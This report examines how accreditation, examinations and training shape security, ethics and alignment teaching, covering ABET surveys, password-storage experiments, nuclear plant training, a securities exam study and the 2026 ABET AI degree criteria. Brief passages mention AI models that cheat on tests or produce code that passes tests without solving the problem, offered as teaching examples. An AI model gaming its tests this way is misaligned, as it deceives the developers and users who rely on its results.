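Schilling has checked university catalogues to see how departments responded. *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Software Engineering* (Schilling, 2023) surveyed all 37 accredited software engineering degrees in the United States. ABET had required security in these degrees since its 2016–17 reviews. A second survey covered a random sample of 81 of the 359 accredited computer science degrees.

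| How the degree covers security | Software engineering | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Required security course | 49% | 43% |
| Topics within other required courses | 30% | 19% |
| No sign of it in the catalogue | 21% | 38% |

The share of computer science degrees with a required security course is close to the 44% of chemical engineering departments that required a process safety course in 2023. ABET let departments in both fields decide how to teach the subject, and more than half in each field chose not to require a separate course.

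A department may teach security even if its catalogue doesn't mention it, because catalogues go out of date and lecturers often teach things that the official description leaves out. ABET's evaluators also read a detailed self-study, which outsiders cannot see. But the same catalogues clearly mentioned other compulsory subjects. For example, the entries for all but one of the software engineering degrees mentioned teaching students how to work out what a client needs. Schilling therefore suspects a real gap in security teaching, which seems reasonable.

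Even the required courses had little in common. Some were about writing secure software, while others were general introductions to cybersecurity or cryptography. When Schilling compared the descriptions of 18 security courses in software engineering degrees, no significant word appeared more than nine times. In 20 descriptions of courses on software testing, the most common word appeared 37 times. Universities seem to agree much less on what programmers should know about security than about testing. They would probably agree even less about alignment, which is a newer subject.

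Schilling notes that ABET's wording is vaguer for security than for some other subjects. The computer science criteria require "substantial coverage" of algorithms, for instance, but only mention the principles and practices of security. The vaguer wording may be one reason computer science degrees document security less often than software engineering degrees. Software engineering departments also had more time to adapt.

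These surveys cannot show how much ABET's requirement changed the degrees, because Schilling did not examine the same degrees before the requirement took effect. Some departments may already have had a security course.

### The best-known universities

Cable (2024), in *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce*, wrote that 23 of the top 24 American universities for computer science did not require a security course. Cable was an adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for defence against cyberattacks, and had reported the same figure more than four years earlier, while still a student.

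The underlying evidence is older than the 2024 article. *Security requirements for computer science degrees*, a list posted online by user cablej, gives the same result, with the University of California, San Diego as the only exception. Many of its links are to degree requirements from 2016 to 2019. A security company's earlier survey of 36 universities, described in Security Magazine's *Study Finds U.S. Universities Failing in Cybersecurity Education* (2016), also found one exception, but it was the University of Michigan. The two counts may have covered different years or different degrees within the same university. Both suggest that compulsory security courses were very rare.

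Accreditation is less common in computer science than in engineering, and some leading departments do without it, but ABET may not explain the difference between Cable's 4% and Schilling's 43%. Schilling's sample contained many smaller universities, which may put more weight on preparing students for a particular job. Cable also counted only universities that required a security class, so a department that taught secure programming within another compulsory course would have been left out, although it could have satisfied ABET.

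In September 2023, CISA held a workshop with computing and security teachers to discuss why security was still optional at so many universities. According to Cable, they gave three reasons:

- Computer scientists tend to regard security as a specialism, like graphics, and not as something every programmer needs.
- Many lecturers never studied security themselves, and they have few standard teaching materials.
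- Companies have not made security knowledge an important factor in hiring, so universities have little incentive to teach it.

One of the workshop's proposals was to add security requirements to the accreditation of computer science degrees, which ABET had already done four years earlier. The participants may have wanted stricter requirements, or some may not have known about the existing ones. Either way, people who teach the subject still considered the issue unresolved.

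CISA has also tried persuasion. In March 2023 its director, Jen Easterly, called on professors to teach secure coding, EdScoop reported. CISA was also considering whether to require universities to teach security if they want to be designated national centres of excellence in cybersecurity. That might motivate departments that value the title, but it would give the others no reason to change.

### Students who stored passwords in plain text

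Researchers at the University of Bonn used password storage to test whether programmers write secure software. A website should never store a password as the user typed it, because anyone who stole the database could read it. The site should instead store a hash, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. When the user logs in, the site repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored hash. It is also good practice to add random data, called a salt, to each password before hashing, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

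In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) paid 40 computing students €100 each to write the registration system for a university social network. The students had eight hours and could search the web. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely, and told the other half only that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

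The researchers counted a solution as secure if it used any kind of hash. None of the 20 students without the security instruction met even this low standard. Two tried and gave up. Of the 20 who had the instruction, 14 tried and 12 succeeded.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the result. Eight of the 20 uninstructed students did not know that hashing and salting were important. Three others said they had cared more about getting the software to work, two said that security was not part of the task, and three knew it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Some of these answers may have been excuses from students embarrassed to admit that they had forgotten or never learned about hashing.

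Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant relationship between taking security courses and storing passwords securely. The students had taken 0.8 such courses on average, and some had taken as many as four. The sample was too small to rule out that courses made a secure solution several times more likely, or less likely. However, every student in the uninstructed group submitted an insecure system, and that group almost certainly included people who had studied security, because at least half of the students had taken a security course and the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

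A larger experiment also found no clear benefit from a background in security. Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017), in *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, gave the same programming tasks to 307 active users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. Results differed with years of experience, but not significantly with security background or between students and professionals. Participants reported their own backgrounds, so "security background" may mean one lecture for some and a job in the field for others. Neither experiment assigned people to take a security course, so neither directly tests what such a course achieves.

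### Professionals working for a client

The students knew that no real user's password was at risk. Of the 28 who failed to store passwords securely, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos. They hired 43 freelance programmers to write the site's registration system and revealed the purpose of the work only after it was finished.

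Only 4 of 21 freelancers stored passwords securely in their first submission when the job description did not mention security, compared with 13 of 21 when it did. The researchers excluded one other freelancer, who had suspected the job was a study. Freelancers did slightly better than students when security was not mentioned and about as well when it was.

The instruction may account for a little less of this gap than the figures suggest. At the lower rate of pay, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job when the offer mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it did not. If freelancers who knew little about security turned down the offers that mentioned it, those who accepted would have been more capable from the start. But the gap was even larger among the students, who signed up before seeing their instructions.

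When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers asked for a secure version. Of the 18 freelancers asked, 12 then hashed the passwords, and the typical freelancer took about three hours to make the change. One asked for an extra €20. Most of them could evidently do the work, but they had regarded it as something a client should request.

But asking for security does not replace teaching it. Eight freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in seconds, and one of them called it "very tough to decrypt". Six used ordinary encryption, which also fails if an attacker obtains the key. Of the 29 who eventually used a hash, ten chose MD5, which is outdated and offers weak protection. Eight of the 20 students given explicit instructions also failed, and most of them blamed technical difficulties.

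Programmers' descriptions of their own habits were unreliable. Thirty freelancers said they would store passwords securely without being asked, but 14 had first submitted an insecure solution. Graduates would probably also overstate their habits if a survey asked whether they normally test their software for security or their models for unintended behaviour.

Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, added 36 company programmers to the comparison and found that they submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students. They also chose stronger settings than the students or the freelancers. But those told to store passwords securely still did significantly better than those who weren't. The programmers knew they were in a study, and those who volunteered may have been unusually confident, so the average company programmer could do worse.

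Later work supports the basic result. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, report that they repeated the freelance experiment without hiding its purpose and found no significant difference in behaviour. In another experiment, 44 freelancers reviewed someone else's code, which stored passwords unsafely, and an instruction to consider security had a similar effect.

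Better tools may also reduce the need for each programmer to remember security. Half of the students worked with Spring, a set of ready-made components that includes secure password storage, while the others had to put the method together themselves. Among students whose instructions mentioned security, seven of the ten with Spring succeeded, compared with five of the ten without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit to quality was clearer, as Naiakshina found that both students and company programmers chose better settings with Spring. But Spring's protection was optional, and no student used it successfully unless the instructions mentioned security.

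If ML practitioners behave like these programmers, an alignment course would have little effect in a company that asks only for a higher score. A graduate might know how to look for a flaw in a reward function but treat the search as extra work that nobody had requested. The same training could have much more effect in a company that routinely asked for such tests. Alignment is also harder to request in one sentence. Experts agree on how to store a password, and a programmer can copy a good method from the web, but a practitioner told to make sure a model is aligned must decide what to test and how much evidence is enough.

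### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

Teaching professional codes is a simple way for a department to cover ethics. The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes such decisions, using 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

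Participants imagined that they were the new lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas on topics such as users' data, code quality and honesty towards customers. Many of the dilemmas were based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

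The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who did not said they would write software to evade a test, or 40% overall. Among the students, 5 of the 29 who saw the code and 7 of the 34 who did not said the same.

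The experiment was a fairly limited test of the code because both groups had read that the company valued ethics, so the comparison shows only what the code added to that message. Each group had about 50 professionals and 30 students, so McNamara and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect. Participants reported what they intended to do, and people may behave better or worse when a real manager is waiting. In other professions, several studies found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, while others found no effect.

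A few minutes with a code of ethics is also much less training than a course in which students discuss cases, practise raising objections and get feedback, so the result is weak evidence about well-taught ethics courses. It is stronger evidence against handing out a code and assuming that students will apply it, which is the easiest way to satisfy an ethics requirement.

Knowing about a real scandal may be more useful. After the questionnaire, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of the 19 had agreed to write the test-evading software. Twelve of the other 44 had agreed, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and notorious cases, much as chemical engineering teachers use videos of industrial accidents. But the students who recognised the scandal may have been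 more interested in ethics, or may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. A university could test whether teaching the case helps by teaching it to a randomly chosen half of a class and giving everyone a similar dilemma, in a different setting, a year later.

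## Required training outside universities: nuclear plant staff and investment advisers

The freelance programmers hired by the Bonn researchers generally stored passwords safely only when the client asked. Employers and regulators in two American industries ask for careful work in advance and can bar people who lack the right training from working. Nuclear plant owners must train their staff to a federal standard, and many investment advisers must pass an exam before a state will license them.

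The nuclear scheme is far more elaborate than the advisers' examination, an ordinary multiple-choice test, but nobody seems to have isolated the scheme's effect on safety. Researchers have, however, linked the content of the advisers' examination to how people behaved at work for years afterwards.

### An industry that accredits its own training

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate, and that October it recommended accredited training institutions for operators and their supervisors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, was founded that December, according to INPO's *Member Services*.

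The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, did not issue a binding rule on training until 1993. NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of the rule, describes a long dispute over who should set the standards. A law enacted in January 1983 gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or guidance. In August 1983, INPO's accrediting board approved its first five training programmes, all at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. When NRC staff proposed a rule in February 1984, INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that it would "end the march to excellence". The industry argued that under a rule, companies would aim only for the legal minimum. One NRC commissioner, Gilinsky, disagreed. He took the industry's push for weak requirements on operators' experience as a sign that it could not yet police its own members.

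The industry got most of what it wanted. In March 1985 the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised not to impose new training rules for two years if companies kept their commitments. By September INPO had set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training to run the process, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC. In April 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had demanded mandatory requirements and that the NRC's policy statements did not qualify. The NRC issued the rule three years later, 14 years after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* calls this history a "Long and Whining Road".

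The delay probably affected plants less than it might seem, because the rule mainly gave legal force to what the industry was already doing. The commissioners rejected one draft as too prescriptive because they feared it would disrupt successful programmes, and they expected accredited programmes to comply with the final version without changes.

### Training that starts from the job

The NRC rule *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* covers nine groups of staff, including shift supervisors, mechanics, chemistry technicians and engineers. Reactor operators, who hold individual licences, come under a separate regulation. The rule requires each plant to work out what its own staff need to learn, using a method called the systems approach to training, and does not list subjects to teach.

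NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, draft guidance released for comment in July 2026, explains how to apply the method. One of its examples concerns the steam generator, in which heat from the reactor boils water. If the water level falls too far, the reactor shuts down automatically. A plant would develop training for this problem roughly as follows:

1. Experienced staff, supervisors and trainers list every task in the operator's job. One of these is to respond when the automatic control of the water level fails.
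2. They choose which tasks need formal training, usually according to how difficult, important and frequent each one is. Staff can pick up an easy task informally, but they may need regular practice for a rare emergency.
3. They break the chosen task into steps and identify the knowledge and skills behind it. The operator has to know which signals feed the controller, and how to control the water by hand.
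4. They write an objective with an action, conditions and a standard. With the reactor at full power and a control signal lost, the trainee must steady the water level before the reactor shuts down.
5. Trainers teach the task and test each person on it separately. A written question about the controller's purpose would not be enough, because the objective calls for action, so the trainee has to do it in a simulator.
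6. The plant watches how trained staff perform at work and revises the training if they struggle.

The NRC accepts 80% as a pass mark for written tests. Under the draft guidance, employees who fail a test on work they already do should stop all related duties until they have studied again and passed a new test. Universities have no similar power to remove graduates from their jobs.

Plants must also carry out the sixth step, which the federal definition of the method, reproduced by CustomsMobile, describes as evaluating and revising training according to how staff perform on the job. ABET requires departments to assess students' abilities, but those students have not yet started work.

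Before a plant adds training to fix poor performance, it also has to check whether training is the right remedy. The cause may be faulty equipment, a bad procedure or staff attitudes. A machine learning company could usefully do the same before adding a course on alignment.

The method works best for jobs that experts can describe precisely. The draft guidance says that different people should be able to carry out a task with consistent results. It also warns that operators of newer, more automated reactors will spend more time supervising machines, so a list of visible actions would leave out much of what they need to understand. Alignment work would be even harder to describe this way because experts agree less about it.

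Many nuclear companies abroad also use the method. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Experience in the Use of Systematic Approach to Training (SAT)* (1998) reports that many of them accept it as international best practice. This shows that the method is respected and practical, but not that it prevents accidents.

### Peer pressure backed by a regulator

INPO requires its members to seek accreditation, according to *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*, an article by the plant owner Entergy. INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its teams visit each plant and report to the accrediting board, which can accredit a programme, put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Plants must also renew their accreditation periodically, so a programme that declines after passing can be caught.

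Much of the pressure comes from other companies. In the mid-1980s INPO's president, Zack Pate, said that companies that missed its deadlines would be publicly identified and suffer "considerable public embarrassment". Owners have good reason to care about each other's plants, since an accident at one can turn the public against all of them. They also have a financial motive, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's plant evaluations when it sets premiums, but those evaluations cover much more than training.

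The NRC has powers that INPO lacks. Its staff observe accreditation visits and board meetings. A plant that loses accreditation does not automatically break federal rules, because INPO aims for a higher standard than the legal minimum. But the NRC then asks for an explanation and decides whether the problem affects safety. If it does, the NRC can inspect immediately and issue orders. Its inspection reports discuss the safety problem but not the programme's accreditation status, which may spare the company some of the embarrassment that Pate threatened.

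Accreditation can also determine whether a nuclear plant opens. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, and its new owner later decided to restart it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* describes full accreditation of the training department as a prerequisite for the restart. A computing department, by contrast, can teach without ABET accreditation.

As of the July 2026 draft, INPO had no accreditation programme for advanced reactors, and the NRC would have to approve one before owners could rely on it. Owners without INPO accreditation must still use the systems approach, and the NRC may inspect their training periodically.

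### Better plants and many possible causes

American reactors have become much more reliable since Three Mile Island. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have at full power, compared with around 90% since the early 2000s. Better training could well have contributed, since a well-trained crew makes fewer mistakes that shut a reactor down. But output also depends on maintenance, refuelling times and equipment, so it is a poor measure of safety and an even poorer one of training.

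In its early evaluation, the NRC looked at training more directly. Between 1985 and 1987 its staff observed accreditation visits and audited programmes at eight companies. They concluded that the industry was making progress, and in 1988 the NRC declared accreditation effective in giving plant staff the qualifications their jobs required. The NRC based this on judgements about training and qualifications and did not measure accidents or errors. It also had a reason to be generous, because Public Citizen was challenging its decision to rely on INPO.

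The NRC later tracked human performance at plants, and its *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* for 2003 includes five years of data on training and work practices. Such data can help the NRC notice a plant where staff are making more mistakes, but they cannot show how many mistakes the same staff would have made without accredited training.

Gregg Ludlam, Entergy's general manager of training, credits the safe operation of the company's plants directly to the quality of training. He has long experience of the system but also an interest in defending it.

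No known study separates the effect of training from that of the other reforms after Three Mile Island. INPO also evaluated management, quality assurance and operating procedures, and plants improved their control rooms and emergency instructions. If a crew handled a cooling failure well in 1990, for example, simulator practice, clearer instruments and a better procedure may all have helped.

The industry also introduced accreditation everywhere within a few years, so no group of similar American plants went without it. Researchers could compare plants accredited in 1983 or 1984 with those accredited later, but the first companies to volunteer were probably among the best run.

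### An examination with fewer questions on ethics

A change to an American securities examination in 2010 allowed a much better comparison. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, designs the Series 66 examination for people who want to sell securities and give investment advice. According to NASAA's *Series 66 Exam Study Guide* (2023), states require it before granting someone both licences. The examination currently has 100 scored multiple-choice questions, and candidates must answer 73 correctly to pass.

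Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80% of the examination, and technical material, such as the theory of capital markets, made up the other 20%. From January 2010, the two parts had equal weight. The ethics questions covered an adviser's duty to put the client's interests first, and the rules questions covered topics such as record-keeping and permitted forms of pay.

In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to study whether the exam's content affected later conduct. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million people at American brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017. Most of their misconduct records came from BrokerCheck, a public database that includes customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and court cases.

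The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the examination. This matters because misconduct may also depend on the employer, the local market and the state of the economy. A bank with aggressive sales targets, for example, may produce more misconduct than a cautious one, whatever its staff have studied. The researchers also accounted for differences in experience and qualifications.

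Advisers who had passed the older version of the exam, which put more weight on rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. This is a large difference for a change in the balance of topics on one exam.

### Why the questions might matter

Kowaleski and colleagues also checked whether advisers who had studied more rules were only breaking fewer of them by accident. They looked separately at theft, fraud and deceit, which every adviser should know are wrong. Ethics Unwrapped's *Can ethics be taught*, a summary from the University of Texas, counts 18,754 of these incidents. Advisers who had taken the older examination were less likely to commit these offences too. The researchers concluded that the examination had changed what advisers considered acceptable, as well as what they knew.

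They suggest that it works by "priming" people, so that early exposure to ethics prepares them to behave well later. The least experienced advisers responded most, and MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) reports that those with several years in the industry or a record of misconduct responded least or not at all. Yet *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that people who pass the examination have already worked in the industry for five years on average. If many experienced candidates hardly responded, the effect on newcomers must have been larger than a quarter.

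The examination therefore did little to change the behavior of the advisers most likely to cause harm. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

The extra ethics content had less effect on advisers at firms where misconduct was common. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter later estimated, in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, that individual supervisors explain as much of the variation in misconduct between branches as firms do. A new adviser who is well trained in ethics may still follow the example of a dishonest manager, just as medical students may learn from a surgeon who treats consent as a formality.

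After Wells Fargo admitted in 2016 that it had opened millions of fake accounts, its advisers who had passed the older examination were the most likely to leave. Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?* reports that, across the industry, advisers with the older examination were 6.5% more likely to leave firms where a major scandal was approaching, and that their departures helped predict scandals the following year. This is an encouraging sign of the advisers' integrity, but a firm that loses its most scrupulous staff could get worse.

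### Other explanations for the difference

The researchers did not randomly assign candidates to an examination. Everyone in the group that took the older version had passed by the end of 2009, so the two groups qualified at different times. Advisers who began their careers around the financial crisis of 2007–2010 may have become more cautious after watching firms collapse. Kowaleski and colleagues tried to account for formative career experiences, but removing every difference between generations of advisers is difficult.

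The new examination may also have attracted or admitted different people. More technical questions could favour candidates who are good at mathematics, whatever their attitude to clients. The researchers argue that such selection does not explain their result.

The pass mark may have changed at the same time, though the evidence is weak. In an online discussion, *The NEW Series 66 Exam* (2010), anonymous candidates wrote that it had risen to 75, and one reported passing the old version in December with 72. Even if it did rise, a higher pass mark would more likely have kept out poorly prepared candidates than made the new group behave worse.

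BrokerCheck also omits misconduct that nobody noticed or reported. Advisers can apply to have complaints removed from their records, and those who qualified earlier may have had more time to do so, which would make them look more honest than they were. Comparing advisers in the same office, who share an employer, reduces some of these problems, but it cannot reveal misconduct that clients never discovered.

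The result is fairly convincing for a study without random assignment, especially because it also holds for obvious wrongdoing. But it comes from one study of one change. Walsh's article quotes an ethics lecturer at MIT who saw lessons for other kinds of business only if other researchers could reproduce the result.

More ethics questions may also have had a drawback. An honest adviser can still lose a client's money by misunderstanding an investment, and Sutherland points out that advisers who studied more technical material might have given better recommendations. The study did not measure the quality of recommendations.

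### Examined content and accredited courses

The Series 66 study is about what an examination covers, not accreditation. No accreditor inspected courses or approved schools for either group. Candidates could prepare however they liked, but they all had to pass the same test to get both licences, so they had a strong reason to study whatever it covered. Students on accredited computing degrees don't have a shared test like this.

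Both groups in the study had to pass an examination, and even the newer version devoted half its questions to rules and ethics. The study therefore compares more coverage with less, and also does not show what happens when a profession first introduces an examination. Barry and Whitener found that engineering students' ethics scores hardly varied with the number of required courses. The two results can both be true, because candidates may study harder for a test that decides whether they can work than for an extra course.

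An alignment examination would also have to test a different ability, that of finding technical flaws. Advisers know without training that they should not steal from clients, so preventing theft is mostly a matter of motivation. But a well-meaning ML practitioner can miss a flaw in a reward function because it is hard to find. More questions about professional duties might make practitioners more willing to report flaws they notice, but they would need technical practice to get better at noticing them.

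## The new American criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning

In July 2026 ABET's computing commission approved the first American accreditation criteria for bachelor's degrees in AI and machine learning. The criteria require seven fundamental topics, including "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". They do not mention alignment or safety, but a department could teach alignment under that heading.

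### From first draft to final vote

In October 2024 ABET made CSAB the lead society for AI and machine learning, a role it already had in six other computing disciplines. CSAB had no date for new criteria at that point. On 24 October 2025 ABET's Computing Area Delegation, which has the final vote on computing criteria, released draft criteria, open for comment until 15 June 2026. The Computing Accreditation Commission approved a revised version a month later.

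The delegation was due to vote on 6 November 2026, and CSAB expected it to approve the text. Neither ABET nor CSAB appears to have announced the result by early December. If the delegation approved the criteria, ABET will first apply them in autumn 2027. If not, the delegation can return the text to the commission, and ABET would continue to judge AI degrees by its general computing criteria, plus any other program criteria that a degree's name implies.

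Three years from the choice of a lead society to the first reviews is fairly quick for ABET. Its security requirement took effect eleven years after a curriculum guide reported that industry was asking for one. But that requirement applied to every accredited computing degree, while the AI criteria apply only to degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or a similar term in the title, so fewer departments had a reason to object.

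### What the criteria require

An AI degree must include at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing, about a third of a typical American bachelor's degree. The other six fundamental topics are:

- the foundations of AI, such as reasoning and search
- programming, data structures and algorithms
- data and knowledge engineering
- machine learning, including deep learning
- the design and implementation of AI systems
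- the infrastructure and workflows that keep those systems running

Students must also study advanced topics, at least one area in which people use AI, and nine credit hours of mathematics and statistics.

The commission made several changes after the comment period, as a comparison of the draft with CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* shows.

| Part of the criteria | Draft, October 2025 | Approved text, July 2026 |
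|---|---|---|
| What graduates can do with AI-based solutions | "design and implement" | "design, implement, and evaluate" |
| Ethics topic | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
| Infrastructure topic | Architecture and infrastructure | Adds workflows and "AI/MLOps", the routine work of deploying and maintaining models |
| The 42 credit hours | AI coursework | AI and computing coursework |
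| Major project | Required | Removed |
| Data visualisation | Required | Removed |

Removing the project probably makes little difference, because ABET's general criteria already require a comprehensive project in every computing degree.

The most useful change for alignment may be the word "evaluate". It is part of a student outcome, so departments must assess it, which they do not have to do for the ethics topic. But a student can evaluate a model just by measuring how often it classifies photographs correctly. The criteria do not require students to look for ways in which the model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, a kind of evaluation that is harder to mark.

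The addition of "secure" brings in attacks on AI systems, which a department could cover without teaching any alignment.

### Two ways to meet the same clause

Like ABET's other curriculum requirements, the AI criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses". Two hypothetical degrees show how much freedom this allows.

The first department adds three one-hour lectures to its introductory AI course, one each on biased hiring systems, the privacy of training data, and people who steal or trick models. Students then take a short quiz.

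The second department requires a three-credit course on testing models for unintended behaviour. In one assignment, students receive a coding model with an excellent training score and have to discover for themselves that it has learned to cheat on its tests. They then correct the reward, retrain the model and check whether it still cheats.

Both departments could tell ABET that they cover secure, ethical and responsible AI. The required 42 credits come to 630 hours of class time, at the usual fifteen hours per credit. The first department spends 3 of those hours on the topic, or about 0.5%, and the second spends 45, or about 7%. The criteria set no minimum, so an evaluator would have little basis for calling the first department's coverage a deficiency. The first department's graduates might be able to explain why a biased hiring system is unfair, without ever having had to work out why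 a model was misbehaving.

ABET requires programmes to satisfy overlapping requirements only once. The first department could therefore save more time by also counting its lecture on the privacy of training data towards the security and privacy topic in the general criteria.

ABET's criteria for other computing degrees are more specific. Data science degrees must cover "legitimate use and algorithmic fairness" as part of data ethics. Cybersecurity degrees must cover eight areas of security, each with a short description, and teach students "adversarial thinking". CSAB could therefore have explained "responsible AI" in a line or two without departing from ABET's usual style. A short phrase was probably easier for universities to agree on, and it will go out of date more slowly.

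### What AI degrees required beforehand

*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, a survey from early 2026, found that more than a third of AI majors and just under a quarter of AI minors already required a course in AI ethics. Most majors did not, though some of these may have taught ethics within other courses. The new criteria would not require majors without a separate ethics course to add one.

The survey could give researchers a baseline for measuring the effect of the criteria. Schilling's surveys of security teaching had no earlier figures for the same degrees, but researchers could survey these AI degrees again in, say, 2032, and compare accredited degrees with those that never applied. Departments that apply may already take ethics more seriously, so a difference between the two groups might not be due to accreditation. Researchers would also have to read the syllabuses, because a course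 in AI ethics may not cover alignment.

### Proposed changes for all computing degrees

The commission also approved three proposals in July 2026 that would affect every accredited computing degree. ABET could publish them for a year of comment only if the delegation agreed to them on 6 November. According to CSAB, ABET will make its final decision in autumn 2027.

One proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the techniques, skills and tools that students must learn. The phrase's place in a list of tools suggests that it mainly concerns how students use AI in their own work. For example, a department might teach students to check code from an AI assistant and to keep a client's confidential data out of a chatbot. It would not have to teach them how to train or test a model.

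Even so, responsible use overlaps with alignment, because a programmer who relies on an AI assistant needs to notice when its code passes the tests without solving the problem. An exercise on this could reach computing students who never take a course in machine learning, but a department could also meet the requirement with a lecture on plagiarism.

Another proposal would define professional responsibilities as obligations to "individuals, organizations, society, and the environment", expressed through established codes of ethics and conduct. ABET already requires graduates to recognise their professional responsibilities, and the definition would make clear that these go beyond loyalty to an employer. However, it might encourage departments to rely on teaching codes. When McNamara and colleagues showed programmers the ACM code, it made no significant difference to their decisions. A code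 also cannot specify how much testing an ML practitioner should do before a company releases a model.

The third proposal would require the people mainly responsible for a curriculum to be qualified through their education, professional preparation or relevant experience in the discipline. Someone who knows AI would therefore have to oversee an AI degree's curriculum, but that person would not need experience of alignment. The AI criteria add no faculty requirement, whereas ABET requires some full-time teachers on information systems degrees to have an advanced degree in that field.

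ABET is considering changes to its computer science criteria on the same timetable. The criteria now require "substantial coverage" of subjects such as algorithms, and the changes would replace that phrase with "fundamental topics". Schilling contrasted "substantial coverage" with the vaguer requirement for security. If ABET removes it, anyone drafting an alignment requirement will have one fewer precedent for demanding more than a brief mention. CSAB also reports extensive proposed changes to the general criteria for master's degrees in computing, with a decision due at the same meeting in 2027.

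### What the curriculum guidelines recommend

Professional societies publish much more detailed guidelines for departments about once a decade. The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced the latest version, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023; Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024). The guidelines are voluntary, but they can influence accreditation, as the ACM's earlier recommendations on security did.

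CS2023 divides computer science into 17 areas and identifies a small core that every student should learn. *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, by Eaton and Epstein, explains the choices behind the AI part, which they helped to write. The core takes 270 classroom hours, 16 of them on AI. The 2013 edition had no AI in the part that every student had to complete. Three of the 16 hours are for applications and social impact, in which students should study a real use of AI, learn about the uses and weaknesses of generative models, and discuss ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability.

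The guidelines' chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* does not list alignment or AI safety as a topic. It comes closest in suggesting that students should be able to describe how generative models fail and how this could affect their use. It also mentions the "unintended consequences" of biased data, algorithms and evaluation. An optional unit on robotics includes human oversight and control.

The chapter's advice on evaluation may be more useful for alignment than its advice on ethics. All students should learn to keep test data separate from training data, try to understand what a model is doing, and recognise what can go wrong when they measure its performance. A graduate who had learned this would know to keep some tests out of the coding model's training.

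However, CS2023 does little to prepare students to examine the reward itself. The core introduces reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, only as one type of machine learning. Students who specialise in AI get an overview of reinforcement learning methods, but most of the detail is optional. A student could therefore complete the core without designing a reward or seeing one go wrong.

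Public comments changed the guidelines slightly. ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023) records a request for more emphasis on ethics. In response, the committee increased the time for applications and social impact from two hours to three, in both the core and the additional material for students who specialise in AI. The extra time also had to cover more material on generative models.

Another commenter wanted a separate unit on AI ethics and social impact. According to ACM's *AI Beta Revision Report* (2023), the committee replied that existing units covered most of the suggested subjects and that teachers should include ethics throughout. The final chapter argues that students benefit from studying ethics together with the methods it concerns. For example, they might use a decision tree to allocate land and then discuss the environmental effects. Chemical engineers have made the same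 argument about process safety, but departments that taught it only within other courses expected the least of their students. Alignment teaching could suffer in the same way if every AI lecturer assumed somebody else was covering it.

Eaton and Epstein had trouble writing advice that would last ten years. Generative models and large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, so the committee had to add them. It also had to keep the core small enough for colleges with few staff. Both problems would apply to alignment, and a detailed list of alignment methods could be out of date before the next edition.

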